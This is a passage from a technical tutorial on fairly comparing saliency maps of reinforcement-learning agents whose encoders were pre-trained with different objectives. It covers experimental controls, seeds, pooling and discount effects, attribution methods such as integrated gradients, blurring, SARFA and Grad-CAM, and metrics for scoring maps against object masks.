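Augmentations are harder to keep the same across agents. Contrastive learning between two views needs them, because matching two unaltered copies of a frame is trivial, so the practical solution is to use the same augmentations with every objective. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, where they added augmentations to a reconstruction method that originally used unaltered images. The strength of the augmentations must also be the same, because it can affect the score. When they gradually strengthened random cropping on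 one task, the score rose and then fell. Some objectives also limit how we can apply augmentations. For inverse dynamics, both frames of a pair must have the same crop, or the paddle will appear to move when it has not.

Every encoder then gets the same number of updates with the same batch size, and every policy gets the same training. A single learning rate for all the objectives may favour one of them, so it is fairer to give each objective the same number of tuning runs and choose its settings by return, without looking at the maps. Auxiliary losses can also make the number of encoder updates unequal. In the continuous-control agents of Li, Shang and colleagues, the encoder gets one update from the reinforcement-learning loss and another from the auxiliary loss on every batch, so an agent with an auxiliary loss updates its encoder about twice as often as one without.

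### How many seeds

Two policies trained on the same frozen encoder can rely on different objects, so both stages of training need several random seeds. For three objectives, we might train five encoders per objective and three policies per encoder, or 45 agents in total. We can then estimate how much an agent's reliance on each object depends on policy training, by comparing policies that share an encoder, and how much it depends on chance in pre-training, by comparing encoders with the same objective.

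Suppose the share of saliency that falls on the texture has a standard deviation of 0.10 across agents trained on the same objective. With $n$ independent agents per objective, the standard error of the difference between two objectives' mean shares is $0.10\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.08 for three agents and 0.045 for ten. A difference of 0.10 could easily be due to chance with three agents per objective, and is only just distinguishable from chance with ten. Li, Shang and colleagues used ten seeds per method in simulated control and twenty in Atari games, but studies that include saliency maps tend to use fewer.

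The best evidence on how much maps vary between seeds comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained 540 agents with PPO on six Atari games, using five seeds per condition, and computed maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Maps of the same frame from agents that differed only in their seed had an average correlation of 0.924. This suggests that maps vary little between seeds, but the stated margin of ±0.001 assumes that 6,000 pairs of maps were independent when they came from only 30 agents. Two maps can also correlate highly over the whole image but differ on something as small as the ball in our game.

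### Controls

The first control is an encoder with the same architecture and random weights, which stay frozen while a policy trains on top. Patterns in its maps cannot come from a pre-training objective, but they can still be substantial. Guo and colleagues compared their networks' maps with a model of where expert human players look, and found a correlation of 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. The untrained networks already responded to visually conspicuous parts of the frame, so a map that highlights bright sprites on a dark background is weak evidence of what the encoder learned from its objective.

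A second control is an agent with the same network, trained end to end on the policy's loss alone. If agents with a pre-trained encoder rely on the same image regions as this control, the pre-training objective has had no visible effect on which regions they rely on.

The third control is an end-to-end agent that also gets the augmentations. Without it, we could mistake an effect of random cropping for an effect of the objective. Li, Shang and colleagues tested 19 methods with self-supervised losses on simulated control tasks, and 11 failed to beat a control of this kind. In their Atari agents, the reinforcement-learning loss used the original frames and only the self-supervised losses used augmented ones, so removing the self-supervised loss also removed the augmentation. They therefore added an agent whose reinforcement-learning loss used augmented frames. It scored worse overall than the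 same agent without augmentation, the opposite of the result on the simulated control tasks, so the control has to be run again for each new environment.

### Freezing, fine-tuning and joint training

If the encoder is frozen, a difference between agents that recurs across seeds comes from what the encoder learned in pre-training. Freezing has to include the running averages that some normalisation layers keep updating even when their weights are fixed. However, if an encoder does not represent the ball, its agent cannot play, and the comparison then shows what a failed agent relies on. The results also may not apply to agents whose encoders continue to learn.

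With fine-tuning, the objective only sets the encoder's starting weights. If the maps still differ after training, the effect of the starting weights outlasted that amount of policy training. If the maps do not differ, the objectives may have produced similar encoders, or the policy's loss may have overwritten the difference. We can distinguish these explanations by training a policy on a frozen copy of each encoder from before fine-tuning.

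Results from joint training are the least general, because they depend on how heavily the auxiliary loss is weighted relative to the policy's loss. Li, Shang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the best weights for several auxiliary losses at once. The weights they found on a running-cheetah task gave the best score on that task of any method with a self-supervised loss, but did less well on two other tasks. Trying several weights, including zero, would show whether reliance shifts steadily as the weight increases. Results also depend on which part of the policy's loss updates the encoder. In Li, Shang and colleagues' continuous-control agents, the part that predicts future reward updated the encoder, but the part that chooses actions did not.

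### Comparing agents at equal return

Agents trained for the same number of updates often differ in skill, and skill alone can change the maps. Guo and colleagues found that their agents' maps became more like human gaze as the agents improved, with an average correlation of 0.81 between score and similarity. Each game's correlation was computed from ten points in training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. However, they also found a correlation of 0.63 across agents trained with other algorithms, including DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods. If our inverse-dynamics agent plays better than our reconstruction agent, its maps might be more focused for that reason alone.

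We can compare the agents at similar returns by saving each one at regular intervals and using the first saved version that reaches a chosen return. We can then repeat the comparison at a few other returns. We should map the image regions each agent relies on using the same frames for all of them, since a better agent also reaches different parts of the game.

Comparing agents at equal return is imperfect too, because the slower learner has had more updates by the time it reaches that return. If an objective improves play by making the policy rely on the ball, matching the agents on return also removes part of the effect we want to measure. It is best to report comparisons at both equal updates and equal return. A difference at equal updates includes any effect that works through skill, while a difference that remains at equal return needs some other explanation. If one agent never reaches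 the other's return, only the comparison at equal updates is possible.

### Other choices that move saliency

Changing the discount factor can move saliency from one object to another. A reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.005 with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.61 with 0.99, and 0.995 with 0.9999. In Guo and colleagues' example frames from Breakout, agents trained with 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, those trained with 0.9999 to the number of lives left, and those trained with 0.99 to both. In the submarine game Seaquest, the 0.9 agents responded to an approaching enemy, while a higher discount factor shifted the response towards the oxygen gauge. The 0.9 agents also scored 15% higher than the 0.99 agents, so skill again changed along with saliency. Value prediction and bisimulation both contain a discount factor, so a comparison that includes them should use the same discount factor throughout.

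The pooling layer at the end of an encoder can matter as much. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, trained simulated robot arms by imitation, using the same convolutional network (a ResNet-18 with random initial weights) and changing only how it summarised its final grid of features. That grid has 3 by 3 positions with 512 channels at each. Average pooling and max pooling keep one number per channel, the mean or the largest activation. Spatial softmax instead outputs the position where a channel responds. It converts the channel's activations $F_{ij}$ into weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the coordinates, here for the horizontal direction:

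$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(F_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{m,n}\exp(F_{mn}/\tau)}, \qquad \bar{x} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights concentrate. The researchers compared these summaries, and the full grid without pooling, on three short tasks and on ToolHang, which requires precise alignment of a tool.

| Pooling | Numbers passed to the policy | Success on three short tasks | Success on ToolHang |
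|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial softmax | 64 | 90.0% | 4.7% |
| Average | 512 | 81.1% | 7.3% |
| Max | 512 | 71.9% | 8.0% |
| None | 4,608 | 70.7% | 8.7% |

On the short tasks, the saliency maps with spatial softmax concentrated on the objects and the gripper, while the others were more diffuse. All these agents had the same training objective within each type of policy. Part of the reason may lie in the arithmetic of the layer. Differentiating the formula gives

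$$\frac{\partial \bar{x}}{\partial F_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij}\,(x_{ij}-\bar{x})}{\tau},$$

which is close to zero wherever the channel barely responds. The gradient of an average over nine positions is 1/9 at all of them, whether they show the object or bare table. A gradient map can therefore look more focused with spatial softmax even if the features underneath are the same. It can also have a gap at the object itself, because the gradient is zero at a position that coincides with the average.

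The order of the success rates reverses on ToolHang, perhaps because a 3 by 3 grid is too coarse for precise alignment. Removing the last stage of the encoder, which leaves a finer grid, raised the success rate of spatial softmax from 4.7% to 7.3%. If each figure rests on 150 attempts, as in the paper's main ToolHang results, the whole column ranges from only 7 successes to 13. On the short tasks, the agents with the cleanest maps were also the most successful, which weakens the comparison of their maps. The policies trained with flow matching, one of the three types in the study, would allow a fairer comparison because spatial softmax and average pooling had similar success rates there (88.7% and 86.0%).

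In an older experiment on Atari games, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) changed the network more drastically. Their paper, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, describes an agent with an attention bottleneck. Its encoder produces a grid of 27 by 20 positions. At each step, the policy's recurrent layer issues four queries, and each query weights every position by how well the features there match the query. The policy's only information about the current frame is the four resulting weighted sums over the grid. When the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, scores on four games did not get worse, so the policy was mostly using the positions with high weights.

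Mott and colleagues also computed blur-based saliency maps for this agent and for an ordinary feedforward agent, both trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward. In their example from Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for the choice of action were similar. Both agents responded mainly to the area around the player, though the attention agent's map was sharper. The maps for predicted future reward were very different, with the ordinary agent responding mostly to the score display and the attention agent to paths the player might take through the maze. We cannot attribute this difference to the bottleneck alone, because the ordinary agent also had a deeper encoder and no memory, and it played worse, at 196% of the human score compared with 443%. In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) replaced the attention agent's recurrent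 layer with a transformer. The resulting agent played well, but George judged that its attention maps did not explain its actions well enough.

Training data can have a large effect even when the network and the objective stay the same. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, and varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. On new levels, the two agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% and 64%, while those trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. The researchers traced each agent's prediction of future reward back to a hidden layer of its network and grouped the results into eight features. With 100 training levels, the features responded to irrelevant background objects, and the agent seemed to have memorised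 how much time was left in each level.

Two of the researchers also rated what share of the features made sense. The average rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000, though it was lowest in between, at 13% with 300. These ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The researchers acknowledge that they could partly guess the number of levels, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The scores on new levels are firmer evidence because the two agents at each setting scored nearly the same. A comparison of objectives on a game like this could therefore mislead if one encoder was trained on more levels than another, and equal return on the training levels would not reveal the problem.

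### A checklist for published comparisons

The following questions help to decide whether a published difference in saliency can be credited to the objective.

1. Did all the encoders learn from the same images, with the same number of levels and the same player? If not, the data may explain the difference.
2. Are the encoder, the pooling, the size of the representation and the policy identical? If each objective kept its original network, the difference belongs to the whole method.
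3. Did every objective have the same augmentations at the same strength, and is the difference absent from an agent trained with augmentation alone?
4. Do the agents match in updates, tuning effort and discount factor?
5. Was the encoder frozen? If not, look for maps made with the encoder as it was before fine-tuning, or for results at several weights of the auxiliary loss.
6. Does a random frozen encoder produce the same pattern?
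7. Is there still a difference at equal return?
8. Is the difference larger than the variation between seeds, counting agents rather than frames?
9. Did the researchers score the maps on many frames chosen in advance? A few example frames can suggest a difference but not establish it.

The same questions apply when agents differ in something other than the objective. Chen, Hu and colleagues varied the pooling, and their study does well on the first four questions because its agents shared their data, network and training schedule. But it used only three seeds, the agents differed in success, and it showed the maps without scoring them. It is fairly good evidence that pooling changes how often the robot succeeds at the short tasks, but much weaker evidence that pooling changes which regions the policy relies on.

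## Computing saliency maps and scoring them

A saliency map explains one output of a network, so we have to choose the output before the method. A visual agent computes many numbers from each frame, and an object can affect some of them but not others. In Breakout, for example, the number of lives left may change how much reward the agent expects without changing where it moves the paddle.

### Choosing the output to explain

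A map of a single component of the representation shows what the encoder responds to, and computing it doesn't involve the policy. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) includes such maps for agents that swing up a pole on a cart, with a pole length that varied between episodes. Each representation had 56 components. In an agent trained only by reinforcement learning, single components responded to many parts of the image. In an agent also trained with an auxiliary loss that discourages components from sharing information, some components responded specifically to the pole's length.

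To find out what the policy relies on, we have to explain something that the policy outputs. The obvious candidate is the probability of the chosen action, but a confident agent then gets a faint map. If $y_b$ is the logit of action $b$ and $p_b$ is its probability, the gradient of the chosen action's probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x_i} = p_a\left(\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b p_b\,\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

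When a pixel affects only the chosen action's logit, the gradient of that action's probability equals the gradient of its logit times $p_a(1-p_a)$. This factor is 0.16 when the agent gives the action a probability of 0.8, and about 0.001 when it gives it 0.999. Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency from the logits instead of the probabilities and found that this gave sharper maps.

Logits have a different weakness, which is that a region can shift them all equally without changing the action probabilities. Subtracting the average logit from the chosen action's logit removes this problem. The problem is worse for Q-values, which predict the future reward of each action. If the agent can still return the ball after one wrong move, the Q-values for up, stay and down might be 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. A saliency map of the largest Q-value would mostly show what makes the position good, rather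 than what makes "up" the best action.

The state value predicts future reward without reference to any action, so it is the right output for studying what the agent expects but not why it acted as it did. Policies with continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, have no logits, so we can map each component of the action separately or sum the squared changes over all components.

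### Cost and the role of the policy

The common methods differ in how much computation they need and in whether the policy enters the calculation.

| Method | What it measures | Computation per frame | Does the policy enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Effect of a tiny change in a pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, if the output belongs to the policy |
| Integrated gradients | Effect of fading a pixel in from a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Yes, on the same condition |
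| Local blurring | Effect of blurring a small area | 257 forward passes for an 80 by 80 frame | Yes |
| SARFA | Effect of a change on the chosen action in particular | As for blurring | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Activations weighted by their average gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, through the weights |
| Eigen-CAM | Strongest pattern in the activations | One forward pass | No |
| Encoder attention | Weights between image patches | One forward pass | No |

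Eigen-CAM and encoder attention do not use the policy, so they give identical maps for two policies on the same frozen encoder, even if one policy relies on the ball and the other on the texture.

### Input gradients

The simplest saliency score is the size of the gradient, $S_i = |\partial y/\partial x_i|$. In a colour image, each pixel has three gradients, whose absolute values we can add.

The gradient can be zero at a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. In the ball-and-paddle game, the logit for "up" may stop rising once the ball is bright enough to detect. The gradient at the ball's pixels would then be zero even if the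 agent cannot play without them.

Gradients also describe changes that never happen in the game, such as the ball getting slightly dimmer instead of moving. The black pixels next to the ball, where it would appear if it were a little higher, may have larger gradients than the ball itself. Greydanus and colleagues similarly argue that one reason gradient maps are hard to read is that following the gradient tends to produce images unlike any real frame. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the frame. This reduces speckle in the map, but it still measures the effect of changes in brightness.

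### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by following the output along the whole path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, we blend the two images in $m$ equal steps, compute the gradient at each step, average the gradients, and multiply each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline. For the function above with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

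The attributions add up to $y(x) - y(x')$, apart from the error from using finitely many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and increasing $m$ if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also gives 20 to 300 as the usual range.

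The choice of baseline strongly affects the map. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so any input equal to the baseline gets an attribution of zero, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out. With the usual black baseline, a black enemy on a light background gets no saliency however much the agent relies on it. A baseline can even determine the result of a comparison in advance. If the baseline is the same frame with the ball and paddle removed, all the saliency falls on the ball and paddle for every agent, because every other pixel equals the baseline.

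Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero. This is reasonable for an image classifier because a black image contains no object. A game agent has no such neutral frame. It outputs logits for black screens too, although its training probably included none, and two agents may respond differently. It is therefore safer to repeat a comparison with a second baseline, such as a heavily blurred frame, and to use the same baselines for every agent.

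Even with a good baseline, the method has to divide credit between objects that matter only together. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from baseline to actual value, gives half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. An agent that compares the heights of the ball and the paddle needs both objects, so a map that favours one of them may reflect the method more than the agent.

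A pixel's attribution is negative when the pixel lowers the chosen output. Dunion and colleagues took absolute values before drawing their maps, and we have to do the same before computing the share of saliency on an object. After this step, the attributions no longer add up to the change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also splits an output among pixels, but passes it back one layer at a time by fixed rules that preserve the total. Beylier and colleagues used it as their main method because its maps are sharp and it takes less computation than perturbing the image many times. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. The objection is serious when comparing training objectives, since encoders trained on different objectives will have different weights even where their agents respond identically.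 Beylier and colleagues sensibly repeated their key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

### Blurring one area at a time

Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small area of the frame and measured how much the output changed. For a frame $I_t$ and a location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij},$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a soft circular mask that fades out from $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near the location the blurred copy replaces the original, and further away the frame is unchanged. The blur and the mask are both Gaussian, with standard deviations of 3 and 5 pixels. If $y$ is the vector of logits and $V$ is the state value, the two saliency scores are

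$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y(I) - y(I')\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2,$$

where $I'$ is the sequence of frames with only the latest one altered. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction takes 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames instead of 6,400, and the researchers then enlarged the map to full size.

The action and value maps often highlighted different regions. In Breakout, a strong player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. The value map was nearly blank before a tunnel began, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues also saved a version of each agent every ten million training frames and computed maps for all the versions on games played by the fully trained agent. Early Breakout maps were diffuse. With training, the action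 map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the corner where the tunnel goes. Comparing one agent's action maps with another's value maps would therefore show a large difference even if the agents were identical.

The method blurs only the latest frame, so it can miss what an agent remembers from earlier ones. As the ball approached in Pong, the action map covered the agent's own paddle and hardly touched the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's path is fully determined, so the agent need not keep watching it, and they take this as evidence that the agent has overfitted to its opponent. But an agent with a recurrent layer could work out the path from the earlier, unblurred frames, so low saliency on the ball does not mean that the policy doesn't rely on it. Blurring the ball in several successive frames would be a better test. Greydanus and colleagues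 did test memory separately, by shrinking the recurrent layer's stored values by 1%. This changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they acknowledge that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Blurring also affects small objects far more than large ones. Under this blur, a 2 by 2 white ball on black drops from a brightness of 1 to about 0.07, while the centre of a white square 30 pixels wide does not change. An agent could therefore rely heavily on a large plain object even though the map shows saliency only along its edges. The soft mask is also wider than a small object, so the ball's saliency spreads over a patch perhaps 10 pixels across, and the method cannot separate the ball from the paddle when they are close together.

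### SARFA

The blurring score adds up changes in all the logits, so it also highlights regions that have nothing to do with the chosen action. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a chess position in which White's best move traps two black pieces. Removing the white queen makes every white move worse, so older methods mark the queen as salient even though it has no part in the tactic. They propose SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) as an alternative.

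SARFA converts the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax, $P(s,a) = e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, and measures how far a change to the state lowers the preference for the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

It then leaves out $\hat a$, computes the preferences among the remaining actions before and after the change, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The final score combines the two:

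$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose the Q-values for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0. Blurring the ball lowers the Q-value for up to 1 and does not change the other two. The preference for up falls from 0.67 to 0.42, $D$ is 0, and $S$ is 0.39. Blurring the score display lowers all three Q-values by 1. The preferences do not change, so $S$ is 0. Greydanus and colleagues score logits by half the sum of squared changes. Applied to these Q-values, this measure would give 0.5 for the ball and 1.5 for the score display.

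The factor $K$ affects the score less than we might expect. If blurring the ball also swapped the Q-values of the other two actions, $S$ would drop only from 0.39 to 0.36. Whether it should drop at all is debatable, since a policy that changes its second choice has responded to the region. More importantly, the softmax depends on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the Q-values would be 20, 10 and 0, and blurring the ball would lower the first to 10. $S$ would then be 0.67 instead of 0.39. SARFA maps are therefore comparable only between agents whose Q-values have the same scale. The formula also needs a rule for changes that make the chosen action more likely, because $\Delta p$ is then negative and the denominator can approach zero. The simplest option is to set those scores to zero.

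Puri and colleagues tested SARFA with 40 chess players, who solved puzzles with or without a saliency map of the correct move. Players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map, 72% with SARFA, 41% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with a third method based on the chosen action's Q-value. This is good evidence that SARFA's maps help people find the right move, but weaker evidence about what the chess engine relied on, because a map could help a player by marking pieces that the engine weighted quite differently.

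### Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Grad-CAM, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on one of the encoder's convolutional grids instead of on pixels. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Each channel gets a weight, the average gradient of the output over the grid, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

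$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

We then stretch the small map over the full image. The Pong network of Greydanus and colleagues ends in a 5 by 5 grid, so each position would cover 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to isolate the ball.

Averaging the gradients suits image classifiers because an object's class doesn't depend on its position, but in control tasks the position often determines the action. Suppose one channel responds to the ball, and the policy raises the logit for "up" when the ball is in the top half of the frame and lowers it equally when it is in the bottom half. The gradient is +1 over the top half of the grid and −1 over the bottom half, so its average is zero, and Grad-CAM gives the ball no saliency even though the ball alone determines the action. Multiplying each activation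 by its own gradient before adding up the channels avoids this cancellation.

Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, used Grad-CAM to inspect encoders for agents that play Minecraft and two other games by behaviour cloning. They computed a map for every action and averaged the maps, so an object that matters for only one of Minecraft Dungeons' 15 actions could nearly disappear. They took the activations from the last block of each convolutional ResNet encoder and from just before the last attention block of each transformer. The encoders' grids also differed in size. A transformer that they trained on 128 by 128 pixel images, in 16-pixel patches, has 64 positions, while the pre-trained DINOv2 encoders, which split 224 by 224 pixel images into 14-pixel patches, have 256. Each position covers 1.6% of the image in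 the first case and 0.4% in the second, so the DINOv2 encoders can produce more concentrated maps for reasons unrelated to their training objective. Schäfer and colleagues caution that the maps varied greatly between images and encoders, and that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them.

Eigen-CAM uses the same grid but no gradient. We arrange the activations in a matrix $A$ with one row per position and one column per channel, and compute its first right singular vector $v_1$, the unit vector $v$ that maximizes $\lVert A v\rVert$. The map is $S = A v_1$, a weighted sum of the channels with the weights chosen to capture the most activation. If an encoder responds strongly to the background texture, the map will highlight the texture whether or not the policy uses it. The sign of $v_1$ is arbitrary, so the map can be inverted unless the software fixes the sign by some rule.

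### Attention maps

In a transformer's attention layer, a query vector $q$ is compared with a key vector $k_i$ for every patch, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of value vectors $v_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The attention map shows the weights $a_i$. What a patch contributes also depends on its value vector and on what the policy does with the sum. For example, suppose two patches have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the policy multiplies the output by a vector that gives 0 for the first patch's value vector and 2 for the second's. The first patch then contributes nothing to the logit and the second contributes 0.6, the opposite of what the attention map suggests.

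Sundararajan and colleagues add that information can bypass attention, for example through a recurrent layer's memory. In the late layers of a deep transformer, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so a high attention weight on it may not reflect what the patch itself shows. Each layer also has several sets of weights, called heads. We need to decide which layer and heads to use, or how to average them, before seeing the maps, because choosing the most attractive map afterwards could make almost any encoder look focused.

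Attention inside the agent's own decision network is more closely tied to the policy. In the bottleneck agent of Mott and colleagues, the policy network generated the attention queries. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) inserted an attention layer between the convolutional grid and the rest of the network, and trained the whole network on reward. The policy's loss therefore shapes the attention weights, but the saliency map still does not account for the layers after the attention. To make the map, the researchers drew each weight over the whole area of the image that can influence its grid position. Adding the attention layer to the standard encoder left the scores about the same. An encoder in which these areas were smaller gave sharper maps, but the agent earned less reward.

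### Turning maps into numbers

It is easy to cherry-pick a few striking maps, so a comparison needs a score for every frame. An invented frame from the ball-and-paddle game, 84 by 84 pixels (7,056 in total), can illustrate how the scores behave. The task-relevant mask consists of a 10-by-10-pixel box around the ball and a 5-by-20-pixel box around the paddle, which together cover 200 pixels, or 2.8% of the frame.

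The most direct score is the share of saliency inside the mask $M$:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in M} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

Suppose the share of saliency inside an object's mask is 34% for agent A and 10% for agent B. A map that spread saliency evenly over the image would have a share of 2.8%. Dividing each agent's share by this figure gives its enrichment, which is about 12 for A and 3.5 for B. The division doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, because both use the same mask, but it matters when we compare objects. The bricks in Breakout, for example, would get a large share even from an even map because they cover a large area.

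Both scores are sensitive to faint saliency spread over the frame. If we doubled the total saliency in A's map by adding the same amount to every pixel, the share would fall from 34% to 18%, even though the peaks would stay in the same places. Gradient maps often contain this kind of background saliency, so we should compare shares only within one method.

We can instead mark the highest-scoring pixels and measure how well they match the mask. Suppose we mark the top 200 pixels for each of A and B, the same number as in the mask, and 120 of A's and 40 of B's fall inside it. The usual measures are then as follows.

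- Precision is the fraction of marked pixels that lie in the mask, so for A it is 120/200 = 0.60.
- Recall is the fraction of the mask that we marked. It is also 0.60 for A, because the two areas are equal.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides the overlap by the total area that either one covers. For A it is 120/(200 + 200 − 120) = 0.43.

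| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of saliency | 34% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Enrichment | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Precision, recall and F1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Intersection over union | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Accuracy, the fraction of all pixels classified correctly, is misleading here. A blank map, which marks no pixels, scores 97.2% because 6,856 of the 7,056 pixels lie outside the mask. Agent B's map marks seven times as many relevant pixels as expected by chance, yet it has lower accuracy than the blank map.

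F1 and intersection over union ($J$) always rank maps in the same order on a single frame because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$, so there is little reason to report both. All of these measures depend on how many pixels we mark. If we marked the top 5% of the frame, or 353 pixels, even a perfect map could not have a precision above 0.57.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random pixel from inside the mask has a higher score than a random pixel from outside, so chance gives 0.5. When the mask is small, a poor map can still have a high AUC. Suppose 343 background pixels outrank the whole mask, and the mask outranks everything else. AUC is then 0.95, but none of the top 200 pixels are inside the mask. We should therefore report precision or share alongside AUC.

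Some studies replace the mask with a record of where people look. Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention maps with the gaze of human Atari players using three scores. Normalised scanpath saliency rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. KL divergence measures how much the map differs from the distribution of gaze. Shuffled AUC measures how well the map separates the points where people looked in this frame from points where they looked in other frames, so always highlighting the middle of the screen doesn't raise a map's score.

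We can apply the same idea to masks by scoring each map against the mask of its own frame and again against the mask of a randomly chosen frame. In our game, the paddle is always at one edge, so a map that highlights that edge in every frame will score well both times without following the paddle. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the saliency moves with the objects.

### Averaging over frames and agents

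The share can be averaged over frames by taking the mean of the per-frame shares or by pooling the saliency first, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose one frame has a total saliency of 10, half of it in the mask, and another has a total of 1, with a tenth in the mask. The mean of the two shares is 30%, but the pooled share is 46%, because most of the saliency comes from the first frame. The mean of shares is usually better for comparing agents, since the total depends on the scale of each agent's logits. However, it gives full weight to frames where the output barely responds to anything, so it is worth checking whether those frames change the result.

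Beylier and colleagues averaged over 50 labelled frames and kept the same frames throughout training, so any change in the average had to come from the agent. They used only frames in which every object was visible and none overlapped, which makes the labels unambiguous but leaves out the moment when the ball touches the paddle. A larger sample spread over many games, with frames grouped by situation, would show whether agents differ mainly when the ball is close. After averaging over frames, each agent contributes one number to the comparison across seeds.

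### Who draws the mask

A simulator can usually label which pixels belong to each object, but people still have to judge which objects are relevant. Puri and colleagues asked three chess experts to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles and kept the pieces that a majority chose. SARFA matched those choices better than the two older methods. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it measures what strong human players consider important, and an agent may win in other ways.

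Object masks also leave out useful empty space. In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues found that both the action map and the value map tended to cover the area above the agent's ship, which may indicate whether the ship is sheltered or has a clear shot. Scoring with an object mask would count that saliency as distraction. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly object to scoring image classifiers by the share of attribution inside a box, because the leaf under a butterfly can legitimately help to identify the butterfly.

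Some objects are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, which is only an indirect clue to the ball's height. An agent that steers by the paddle looks well focused if the mask includes it and distracted if the mask doesn't. Relevance also depends on which output the saliency map explains, because the score display and the lives left may be relevant to the state value but not to the next action.

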